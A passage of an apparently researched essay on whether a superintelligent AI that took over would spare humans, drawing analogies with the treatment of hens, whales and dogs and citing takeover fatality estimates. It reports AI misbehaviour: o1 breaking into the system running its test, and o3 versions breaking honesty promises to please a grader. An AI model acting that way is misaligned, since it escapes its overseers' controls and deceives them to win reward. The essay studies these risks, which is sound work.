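Speech can tell a stronger party what weaker beings want, but it can't make that party care. A superintelligence could probably work out what humans want without asking, so an AI that ignored their wishes would be more like an egg producer who disregards what hens want than a dog owner who can't tell what the dog wants. People have often ignored others who said clearly what they wanted. In 1838 Cherokee leaders sent Congress a petition with more than 15,000 signatures against removal from their land, and the US Army removed them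 that year anyway.

Speech would be most useful with an AI that already cared about humans in Christiano's sense, because the AI could check its plans against what people told it. But the AI might also shape their answers. Dogs crave human company partly because people bred them to, and the owners in the interviews often named affection first when they described their dogs. An AI could similarly change people, by persuasion or over generations, until they sincerely wanted whatever it preferred to give them and had no complaints to report when asked.

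### A benevolent master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that humans would lose their freedom even if an AI avoided all these failures and gave them exactly what they wanted. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, starts from a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970 about computers taking control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

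The argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which being free means not being dominated by anyone. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. The stronger party need not actually interfere. An owner who gives a dog the run of the house still dominates it, because the owner could shut the door tomorrow. A dictator who interferes only for people's own good also dominates them. On Pettit's view, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions. Sparrow adds that their ultimate check on a government is the ability to overthrow it, which humans could not do to a superintelligence.

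Some researchers hope to guarantee that an AI would never want to act against human interests. Sparrow replies that humans would still be unfree as long as the AI could harm them if it wanted to. To avoid this, the AI's design would have to make that desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a being with that limit would count as an agent. Fixing an AI's motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests were slightly wrong.

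Pettit suggests testing whether people are free of domination by asking whether they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects that humans would fail this test even with a friendly superintelligence. Because its goodwill might run out, they would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs work to please the people who feed them.

This is a demanding idea of freedom. On a more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want, so humans would be free if a friendly AI left them alone. A similar disagreement came up in an online discussion of whether AIs would care about humans. One commenter argued that Superman is the de facto ruler of the Earth, though he interferes little, because he could demand almost anything and nobody could stop him. Another denied that power alone makes someone a ruler.

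Someone who accepts Pettit's theory can still care a great deal about which master they get. A pampered dog and a beaten one may be equally in their owners' power, but the pampered dog has a much better life. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances humans might be right to agree to become an AI's pets. He still sees the prospect as a threat. He objects to the AI's power, so evidence that it would be kind would not resolve his objection. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

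## Whether humans would be cheap to spare

People usually have to give up something they notice to spare animals. A detour adds minutes to every journey, and a farmer who stops using cages can lose the farm. An AI with the resources of many stars might hardly notice what it gave up to spare humans, which is one of the main reasons for thinking the comparison with animals fails. Under the trade-off rule, even very weak concern might be enough if *C*, the cost of sparing humans, were close to zero.

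### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gives the most detailed numbers for this claim in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. All of his numbers are conditional on a takeover having happened. If the AIs had no reason to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. The AIs might boil the oceans or take apart the living world for energy and materials. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

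A delay matters to an AI that wants as many resources as possible in the long run, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Roughly one in several billion of the reachable galaxies is lost each year, so an AI that waited a month would lose about one part in tens of billions. Greenblatt puts the loss at well below one billionth of the resources that AIs would eventually reach.

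The share of its resources an AI would need to spare humans depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks that even leaving Earth's environment intact would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Moving people into shelters while the oceans boiled would use less, and scanning their brains to run them as software might take about a trillionth. He counts scanning as death if the person would object to it on reflection. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might therefore choose the shelters, and people would survive but lose everything outside them.

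His forecast combines several rough guesses.

| Question | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| Do the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive? | 85% |
| Would a small motivation fail to protect them from industrial expansion? | 20%, or 15% after allowing for AIs that care much more |
| Does a small motivation exist, and is it enough? | About 70% |
| Does industrial expansion kill a large fraction of people? | 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction |
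| Do the AIs actively want to kill people, or do something as bad to them? | 8% chance of many deaths, including 4% for extinction |
| Does the takeover itself kill people, if expansion does not cause extinction? | 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction |

The three chances of extinction add up to about 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points. He therefore expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over.

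Much of this depends on the 85% chance that a small motivation to spare humans exists. That figure includes AIs that care about humans themselves and AIs that expect someone else, such as an alien civilization, to reward them for keeping humans alive. One commenter accepted the reasoning but put the chance at no more than 10 to 15%, with only 1% for an AI caring about humans because of its training. The commenter thought that alignment work good enough to make an AI care about people in the right way would also have prevented the takeover. Replacing 85% with 10 to 15% lowers the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%.

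John Clark Levin expects around 89% of people to die after a takeover, mainly because he doubts that an AI would stop halfway. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight desperately, giving an AI that had been willing to spare them a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner crashes, few of which kill about half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles does so. If Levin is right, an AI that spared humans would have to deal with their resistance as well as accept a delay. Resistance would be a small problem for an AI that had complete control before it began to expand, and Greenblatt thinks such an AI would give up the least by sparing humans.

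### When a small motivation fails

Greenblatt thinks that if an AI were impatient, a very small motivation to spare people would not stop its industrial expansion from killing them. His example is an AI that would lose much more than a millionth of the available value by waiting a month. This takes very little impatience by human standards. Losing a millionth each month amounts to discounting the future by about 0.0012% a year, while people who plan investments often use a rate of several percent. At 5% a year, a month's delay loses about 0.4%, some 4,000 times as much. Greenblatt adds, however, that impatient AIs would gain less from a takeover and would be more willing to make deals with humans, so fewer of them would take over in the first place.

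An AI racing against other AIs could also lose a lot from a short delay. The same could be true if humans were useful to a rival, or dangerous during the takeover, when Greenblatt expects a small motivation to spare them to do little good.

An AI that slightly wanted to keep humans alive might also never act on that wish. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job of pursuing very small priorities unrelated to their other work, even when these would take few resources. Someone may sincerely want to return a neighbor's casserole dish and still have it two years later. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, and he considers it plausible but unlikely that they would understand their wish to keep humans alive and still fail to act on it.

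### The sunlight argument

Yudkowsky made the best-known case against expecting an AI to spare humans just because it would lose little by doing so in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, or one part in 2.2 billion. If an AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that captures all of the Sun's light, leaving a gap for Earth would reduce its energy supply by that fraction. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford to.

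In a later note, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering people who expect AIs to leave Earth alone, even without caring about it, because the solar system is so large. Arnault could easily buy a $77 Lego set, but his wealth does not make him want one. He also could not fund every possible $77 purpose, since he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares add in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that keeping a pile of forty-one stones at home would take almost no effort, yet hardly anyone does it. Most people also don't give the nearest anthill the little sugar it would need to stay well fed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sparing Earth would take some effort too. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would have to leave a gap that moved with Earth around the Sun, and aim the collectors' waste heat away from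 the planet. An AI that started out on Earth would also have uses for the planet, such as using the oceans as coolant, long before it could enclose the Sun.

One commenter objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and another put the total at around $100 million. That is about 0.06% of his $170 billion, which is more than a million times the fraction in the sunlight example, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that humans would be only one of countless causes an AI could choose.

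Another reply was that humans would only be asking to keep sunlight they already have. Most people see a difference between refusing to feed a stranger and taking the stranger's dinner, but people have rarely applied this distinction to animals and their land. One defender imagined a far-future AI pointing out that humans never set Africa aside for the remaining wild apes and kept only small pieces of low-value land as parks. Someone answered that Earth is a smaller share of the solar system's planets than parks are of Earth's land. This is true by mass, since Earth makes up about 0.2% of the planets' total, but the AI would begin on Earth and might value it for being close, as people value land near a city.

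Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against the claim he was answering, but it does not refute Christiano or Greenblatt, who rely on AIs having a small amount of concern for humans as well as on sparing them taking few resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly concludes that powerful AIs could ensure humanity's survival with very few resources, but would do so only if they cared enough to use them. As an example of such concern, it suggests that humans would probably not want to let an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses die out.

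### How much concern would cover the cost

With budget-share concern, the sunlight calculation shows how little an AI would have to care.

| Fraction of its income the AI spends on humans | How far it covers Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|
| One in a million | About 2,200 times over |
| One in a billion | About twice |
| One in a trillion | About 0.2% of it |

For comparison, a trillionth of today's world output is a little over $100 a year. An AI with so little concern would let Earth freeze but could still keep people alive elsewhere. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. A trillionth of the Sun's output would meet that need nearly 500 times over, and almost five times over even if 99% of the energy were lost in making food.

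These are fractions of one star's output. An AI that had billions of galaxies could give humans the whole Sun and lose far less than a trillionth of its energy. Sparing humans would be harder earlier, while the AI has only the solar system and each year of growth matters. Greenblatt therefore treats the delay at the start as the AI's main loss and the resources people would use later as negligible.

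The size of the fraction doesn't matter under fixed-value concern. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would provide the 800 gigawatts only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with that power. The AI might still care enough. The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's 85% described an AI that values using a star for its own purposes at 1,000 and counts killing one human as a loss of 1. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so the AI would slow down to avoid it. But if it valued giving humans an extra star at only 10, it would never give them one. The commenter thought such an AI very unlikely.

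### Hens without cages

Keeping hens out of cages is a good test of whether people accommodate animals when it is cheap. WATTAgNet reports that in a 27-month study published in 2015, eggs from hens in aviaries (barns with perches on several levels) cost 24 cents more per dozen to produce than eggs from caged hens. Barter (2025), for the campaign group The Humane League, puts the difference at 19 cents. Americans eat about 270 eggs each a year, so at 24 cents a dozen, going entirely cage-free would cost about $5.40 per person a year. This is about 60 millionths of output per person, or less than 100 millionths after adjusting for inflation.

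Figures from the US Department of Agriculture, in USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026), show how far the change has gone.

| End of year | Share of US hens kept cage-free | Hens in cages |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 9.6% | 265.5 million |
| 2016 | 13.4% | 276.1 million |
| 2020 | 28.0% | 235.5 million |
| 2025 | 45.8% | 166.0 million |

By May 2026 the cage-free share was about 48%, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. About 100 million fewer American hens live in cages than in 2012, a large improvement by the standards of farming. But getting halfway to the goal has taken well over a decade, even though it costs each person less than the price of a sandwich a year.

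The gap between cage-free and caged eggs is often larger in shop prices than in production costs. Barter puts the usual gap in shops at $1 to $2.50 a dozen and attributes it to retailers' markups. The gap also varies a great deal. In March 2026, the average advertised price of cage-free eggs was $1.41 higher than that of caged eggs one week and 52 cents higher the next.

The main obstacle for farmers going cage-free is often the initial investment. Agriculture Dive reports that cage-free equipment can cost over $40 per bird, so replacing the remaining American cages might cost about $7 billion. *Challenges Associated with the Transition to Cage Free Eggs* (Caputo, Lusk and colleagues, 2023) found that producers expected cage-free systems to bring in 8% more revenue but raise costs by at least 8 to 19%. Producers also had trouble borrowing unless a retailer promised to buy the eggs for years,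 partly because old cages could no longer serve as collateral. Ten states have banned battery cages, but The Humane League's *2026 Eggsposé* (2026) criticizes some food companies for dropping their cage-free policies.

In the survey reported in *Egg producer attitudes and expectations regarding the transition to cage-free production*, only 45% of American producers rated cage-free housing as better for animal welfare. The producers surveyed expected a cage-free hen to lay 284 eggs a year instead of 295, so supplying the same number of eggs would take about 4% more hens. Martinic, Magrin and colleagues (2026), in *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production*, warn that restrictions on cages could increase total deaths for this reason. Someone who cares about hens could still favor cage-free housing, because a nest and room to spread their wings matter to hens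 every day.

Ending the use of cages would be cheaper in the United Kingdom, where only 17% of eggs came from caged hens in 2025, according to the environment department (Defra) in *Ban the keeping of laying hens, pullets and breeder layers in cages* (2026). These cages are bigger than the old battery cages, which the country banned in 2012, but hens still can't run or dustbathe properly in them. Defra proposes to end their use by 2032, at a cost to businesses and the environment of about £125 million over twenty years. That is roughly £6 million a year, or two millionths of national output. Defra values the benefit to households at £375 million. It estimates a larger net benefit from ending cages in 2030, but preferred an option that would ban new cages sooner and allow existing ones to be used for longer.

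Defra does not expect the market alone to end the use of cages, because some shoppers will always buy the cheapest eggs, and people who buy a cake or a restaurant meal usually can't tell where the eggs came from. The European Union has been even slower. After nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and in November 2026 an EU court ruled that it should have given the public a new timetable, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). The Commission now plans new rules for hens by the end of the year, but leaked plans described in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) would give farmers a 12-year transition.

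Much of this delay comes from dividing the decision among people with different interests. Voters want a ban, shoppers want cheap eggs, and a farmer needs a loan from a bank that may not care about hens. A single AI would have nobody to persuade. It would also have to give up a much smaller share of its resources. Sixty millionths is at least 60,000 times Greenblatt's estimate for sparing humans, so people's reluctance to pay for better barns is weak evidence of what they would do if the share were only a billionth.

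A billionth of world output is somewhat over $100,000 a year, and people readily spend that on a single animal sanctuary, but not on every kind of animal. Biologists have named about two million species, and spending a billionth of world output on each would take 0.2% of the total, about what the world already spends on nature by the broader count. Yet some snails have died out for lack of a little groundwater, because the money goes mainly to places and species that people notice. A cheap cause can therefore go unfunded even when the total budget is large enough, though humans would at least be hard for an AI to overlook.

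### Chickens that grow more slowly

Chickens raised for meat suffer more from fast growth than from cages, since most are never caged. Modern breeds gain weight so quickly that many go lame or develop heart trouble within their six-week lives. Slower-growing breeds are healthier, but they take longer to raise and eat more feed. By American estimates, their meat costs roughly 10 to 25% more to produce. A study commissioned by the European poultry industry estimated that a broader set of reforms, which also gives the birds more space, would raise the cost per kilogram by 37.5%.

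The average American eats about 100 pounds of chicken a year. At a production cost of around $1 a pound, switching to slower-growing breeds would cost each person about $10 to $25 more a year, two to five times the added cost of giving up cages. Such breeds supply only a tiny part of the American market. In Britain, KFC promised to stop using the fastest-growing breeds by 2026 but dropped the pledge in 2024. Dutch supermarkets, however, switched all their fresh chicken to slower-growing breeds by the end of 2023. They moved at about the same time, after years of campaigning, so no chain had to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival.

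### Whaling after whale oil

Whaling continued after a substitute removed one reason for it. Kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps around 1860, and demand from that market collapsed. But whalers soon had steamships and exploding harpoons, which let them catch blue and fin whales that had been too fast before. In the early 1900s, chemists learned to harden whale oil so that manufacturers could use it in margarine. Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, probably more than in all earlier centuries combined.

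Whalers killed about 700,000 whales in the 1960s, more than in any other decade. By then vegetable oils could replace whale oil in margarine and soap, but whaling companies had already paid for their ships, and some governments had other reasons to keep hunting. Soviet fleets killed around 180,000 whales that they never reported, although the Soviet Union had little need for many of the products and would have saved money by sparing the whales. Planners rewarded crews for the size of the catch, and crews sometimes threw away most of the animal.

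The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in the 1985–86 season. The annual catch had already fallen from about 70,000 in the 1960s to well under 20,000, largely because few big whales were left. Antarctic blue whales had declined from more than 200,000 to a few hundred. The moratorium cut the catch to fewer than 2,000 large whales in most years since, and it has probably mattered even more by preventing a revival. Humpbacks off Brazil have recovered from about 450 to about 25,000, and without the moratorium, whalers might have started hunting them again. Japan, Norway and Iceland never fully accepted the ban, but most countries have kept to it even where whales have become plentiful.

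When people kill whales now, it is mostly by accident, which is closer to what Greenblatt fears from industrial expansion. Fewer than 400 North Atlantic right whales remain, and ships and fishing ropes are the main human causes of their deaths. Large ships already have to slow down at certain times and places off the American coast. In 2022 US officials proposed extending the rule to smaller boats, at an estimated cost of $46 million a year, or less than two millionths of national output. The government withdrew the proposal in January 2025, after boaters and ports objected.

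### Whether growing wealth helps

People slaughtered roughly 8 billion land animals for food in 1961, and about eleven times as many in 2024. The human population grew only 2.6-fold over that period, while world output grew about eightfold. As people became richer, they bought more meat, much of it produced cheaply on factory farms. The average American now eats nearly thirty land animals a year, compared with two or three for the average Indian. Growing wealth has so far made the treatment of animals much worse, measured by the number harmed.

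Many of the improvements have also come from rich countries. The European Union banned battery cages, Americans pay to protect wolves and wild horses, and most of the money for conservation comes from wealthy governments and donors. Meat consumption in Germany has fallen from about 60 kilograms per person in the early 2010s to a little over 50. This may be the start of a pattern in which people harm more animals as they escape poverty and fewer once they are rich. But wealth alone does not cause the decline, since Americans are richer than Germans and still eat close to a record amount of meat.

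An individual reform becomes easier to afford as people get richer. Someone whose income doubles will not eat twice as many eggs, so the extra cost of cage-free eggs takes up about half as large a share of their income. This works because people's appetites are limited. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI's would be, because companies train AIs to keep working at harder and harder problems and would replace one that was content to do little. He cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer that had failed to start because of a fault. The model found a way into the system running the test, restarted the computer and obtained the answer. He also argues that an AI with a hundred goals would have a reason to enclose the Sun if more energy helped it pursue even one of them slightly better.

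An AI of this kind would never have resources left over, unlike a person who has eaten enough eggs and still has money. If it had only fixed-value concern for humans, the share of its resources needed to spare them could fall to a trillionth and still be more than it was willing to give up.

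## Whether AI trained on human data would care more about humans

People can shape AI systems much more directly than cows could shape human motives. Those motives evolved among other humans, and any concern people feel for cattle is a by-product. AI developers choose what their systems learn from and reward the behavior they want. They first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and then train it further to be helpful, refuse harmful requests and treat users well.

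Dogs are the closest animal comparison, though here the animal stands in for the AI and not for humans. People bred dogs to be friendly to people, and mostly succeeded, which is why Barnett asked about the golden retriever. But no breeder has had to rely on the friendliness of an animal more capable than humans.

### What one kind species shows

Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to what weaker agents want. He thought humans devote more than a millionth of theirs, so he found it odd to be so sure that AI would be a million times less kind.

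A single example can be strong evidence against extreme rarity. Suppose either half of all intelligent species have a trace of kindness or only one in a thousand do. Finding it in the one species we can observe favors the first hypothesis by 500 to 1. Someone who had thought the second hypothesis ten times as likely as the first should now think the first fifty times as likely as the second.

This calculation fails if people chose the trait because humans have it, like a marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. That humans like art is a poor reason to expect AI to like it, since another species could say the same about its own tastes. Christiano accepted this for art but not for kindness, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, even if the species itself was not kind. Soares could see this argument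 working for a crude kind of concern, such as granting wishes within a budget. He was much more skeptical that it worked for the human way of doing right by others, which he thought people were still choosing because humans have it.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that human kindness depended on a long list of accidents. In Christiano's summary, early humans needed to trade favors, were not clever enough to track favors and kinship exactly, lived mostly among allies, and used empathy to predict each other. Christiano thought the long list supported his own case, because each item seemed able to produce some kindness on its own.

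Suppose there are ten such conditions and each has a 20% chance of holding for a new kind of mind. If any one of them is enough, the chance of some kindness is 89%. If all ten are necessary, it is one in ten million. The first calculation seems closer to the truth for a trace of kindness, since attachment to babies and loyalty to allies could each extend to outsiders. A settled concern for all beings may require many more of the conditions to hold.

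In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that empathy may have begun as a shortcut for predicting other people. Our ancestors had similar brains, so each could use their own as a template for someone else's. This did not keep imagined feelings fully separate from real ones, so people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Training an AI doesn't offer the same shortcut, because the AI starts out nothing like a person and has to learn about people from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares would not be shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think kindness is even less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI.

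Sutskever drew hope from much the same account of empathy, because he expected an AI to model others with the circuits it uses to model itself. The disagreement is partly about what an AI's model of itself would be like. A language model has learned nearly all it knows about minds from human writing, so it may describe itself in human terms. But describing itself that way is very different from being distressed when humans are hurt.

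Soares adds in *Niceness is unnatural* that kindness helped our ancestors win allies, but that a reputation for honesty or being easy to read could also do this. An AI that developers reward for being a good partner might learn one of these traits instead. Even if it did learn kindness, it might feel kind only toward people it could see, notice the inconsistency, and resolve it by dropping the kindness.

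Christiano replied that training also pushes AI toward kindness, in its own ways. Developers select systems for doing what people like, and the systems learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind. He saw no reason to think these pressures were weaker than those that made humans kind. The counterargument he found most convincing was that evolution shaped human motives before humans were clever enough to replace kindness with calculation, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He thought this difference would matter only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

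### Predicting people and becoming like them

Yudkowsky, like Soares, denies that a trace of concern would be much easier to produce than full concern. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he compares producing a trace of concern to building a computer that usually runs the old operating system DOS but runs Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

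A language model that predicts novels, letters and advice columns has to learn in detail what kindness is. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith considers this an important difference from evolution. Natural selection could not have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. AI systems learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before most of the training that shapes their behavior. Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that their motives will be built from those concepts, though he grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

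In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an LLM to an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say next. Learning this does not make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. They think an AI trained only on the kindest things people have ever written would likewise be giving a performance, however moving.

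The analogy between a language model and an actress works better for drunkenness than for kindness. Being drunk makes it harder to predict people, so training would tend to eliminate it, but being kind has no such drawback. An actress also has a life and motives of her own before she takes a part, and it is unclear what in a language model corresponds to them. Still, the lack of a drawback is no reason to expect a model to be kind, and the analogy does establish that kind words can come from something other than kindness.

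In a 2024 interview with Carlsmith, Patel suggested that people tend to become what they pretend to be. Parents punish children for saying things that go against their culture, and the children mostly grow up sharing its values. Carlsmith asked him to imagine waking up as an adult being trained by Nazi children to be a good Nazi. The adult would understand what the children wanted and might play along without believing any of it. Patel thought an AI was more like a toddler who grows up under the training and might well become a Nazi. Carlsmith agreed that developers should aim for training like the toddler's, so that an AI never becomes sophisticated while its values are still very different from the ones they intend.

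Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well current models behave in situations they did not meet in training. He complains that people who treat each incident of bizarre AI behavior as evidence that alignment is hard rarely treat good behavior as evidence that it is easier. He still expects the models' underlying motives to be partly alien, but thinks this need not be disastrous, because an AI with strange motives could still reliably refuse to seize power. That is a reason to expect fewer takeovers, but an AI that has taken over did not refuse, so its training probably went worse than usual.

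Human writing may also have less influence on future systems. One participant in an online discussion thought today's language models were basically fine, mainly because they imitate people, but expected superintelligence to come from a method that did not involve imitation.

### What human writing teaches about weaker beings

An AI that absorbed human attitudes would also absorb those toward the weak. People write affectionately about their dogs and casually about eating bacon. Jotautaitė and colleagues tested how much language models reproduce these attitudes. Their benchmark, SpeciesismBench, consists of 1,003 first-person remarks, such as one from someone delighted with a soft new pigskin jacket. They asked 17 models from six developers whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong.

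On average, the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B classified the most as wrong, at 53%. Newer models did not consistently classify more remarks as wrong. The figure was 30% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 19% and 21% for its successors, 3.7 and 4. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the models people use now.

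The 34% is hard to interpret alone, because the researchers did not ask people to respond to the same remarks. Someone can also object to factory farming without thinking that a person who likes a jacket has done wrong. The differences between uses of animals are more informative, as the models condemned 49% of remarks about fur but only 28% of those about meat, roughly in line with Western custom.

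The influence of custom was even clearer when the researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models went along with the phrase 59% of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but objected 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. People write about pigs and cats differently, even though pigs are no less able to suffer.

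Humans would benefit from an AI that simply followed human custom, because almost everything people write treats human life as especially valuable. But an AI might learn a more general lesson from the same writing about how the strong are allowed to treat the weak.

### Ranking by ability

In a second study, seven models answered questionnaires that psychologists had already given to people. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on the speciesism scale, below the American average of about 3.6. But in the sinking-boat dilemmas, they favored humans even more strongly than adults do, nearly always choosing to save one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs.

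Six further dilemmas suggest how both results could be true. In each, two individuals are dying of the same illness, and there is medicine for only one. Each individual is a human or a chimpanzee, with high or low mental capacity, and both can suffer equally.

| Human compared with chimpanzee | People's choice | Models' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capacity | Human | No preference in all seven |
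| Human has lower capacity | Human | Chimpanzee in five, no preference in two |
| Human has higher capacity | Human | Human in six of seven |

The models also strongly favored the more capable individual when both were human or both were chimpanzees, whereas people did so only weakly. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models rank individuals by mental capacity. On this reading, they save the human from the sinking boat because they rate humans as more mentally capable than dogs, and species itself has little effect on their choice.

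That could be bad for humans living beside a more capable AI, even though it might sound like an improvement on human prejudice. People's habit of putting humans ahead of animals fits at least three rules. When a human chooses between a person and a pig, all three favor the person, but they give different answers when an AI applies them to itself.

| Rule an AI might learn | Result when the AI compares itself with humans |
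|---|---|
| Humans come first | Humans have priority |
| One's own kind comes first | AI has priority |
| Greater mental ability comes first | The more capable AI has priority |

Suppose an AI has to divide scarce electricity between a city and data centers running a million copies of a system more capable than any human. If it set priorities by ability, it would favor the data centers for the same reason the models gave the medicine to the cleverer chimpanzee. Human speciesism, which writers on animals often criticize, would protect the city if the AI had learned it as a rule to favor humans.

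The danger depends on details that the dilemmas leave out. Both patients in the dilemmas can suffer, and an AI that doubted its own capacity to suffer might put humans first for that reason. Choosing whom to save when only one can live is also different from harming someone for a small gain. An AI that ranked humans below itself could still spare them if it had enough power for both. The models may have considered ability only because the question drew attention to it. Jotautaitė and colleagues did not test whether an irrelevant trait would have had the same effect.

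### Teaching compassion for animals

If concern for one kind of weaker being spreads to others, teaching an AI to care about animals might also protect humans. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this in *Alignment midtraining for animals* using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They gave one copy midtraining, an extra stage between learning to predict text and learning to answer requests, on about 2,500 documents written by another model. The documents, many in the style of institutional reports, linked being a helpful and honest AI with empathy for nonhuman beings. The researchers trained a second copy on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers.

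The researchers then gave both copies ANIMA, a 26-question test about animal welfare, and repeated the test after training them further on ordinary requests unrelated to animals. The model that wrote the documents also graded the answers.

| Unrelated training examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

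The documents gave the first copy a large lead, but most of it was gone after 2,500 training examples unrelated to animals, and after 5,000 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The second copy's score rose during this training, perhaps partly because the test also measures skill at answering questions. A model with no special training on animals improved from about 10% to between 17% and 20% after ordinary training of this kind.

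In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on the animal documents with one trained on documents about urban density. The animal documents never mentioned humans, but the model trained on them scored higher on a 15-question test of compassion for humans, and the difference remained after further training. Concern that spreads from one group to another in this way would help humans if they became the weaker party. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one small model and short tests, and the researchers did not correct for multiple statistical comparisons.

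It is also unclear how long the effects of such training last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that an earlier study by Tice and colleagues found that the effects of similar documents survived later training, and they suspect that the order of the training stages explains the difference. Developers train their models on far more than 5,000 further examples, so compassion training would be of little use if later training easily overwrote it.

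It is less clear that concern spreads from humans to animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues regard their results as weak evidence against the idea that making AI serve human interests will automatically make it care about animals. A model could learn to be considerate toward its users without learning any compassion for the weak. It would then have no obvious reason to stay considerate once those users lost their power over it.

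### Users and graders

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model may behave well because it cares about people or because it has learned what graders reward. The two motives look the same as long as graders reward good behavior, but they would lead to different behavior after a takeover, when no grader could influence the AI. Kindness learned from graders would be like the kindness Samuel Butler expected from machines, which depended on the machines needing people.

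Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the grader's wishes did not matter to the model, the first copy should have broken the promise no more often than the second.

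The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, so the model's beliefs about the grader came to matter much more. In tests of coding style, where the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leaders or European law, the model also became more likely on average to side with the grader. Its choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

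These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they differ from the product OpenAI released. The tests also provide little evidence about whether the model cares about anyone's welfare, because the wrong style of quotation marks doesn't hurt the user. A model that usually chooses what the grader prefers could still have the trace of kindness Christiano has in mind, which would show only when almost nothing else was at stake.

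The results are still a problem for the argument that training will produce kindness because it rewards kindness. They show that rewarding good behavior can instead make a model more attentive to the reward. They are also relevant to the argument about timing, because honesty was a disadvantage whenever the grader rewarded finishing the task. Developers can try to make graders reward only what they want, but a model that does whatever the grader rewards would also score well under a perfect grader.

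Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which it wrote nothing about being graded.

### What developers ask for and what answers can show

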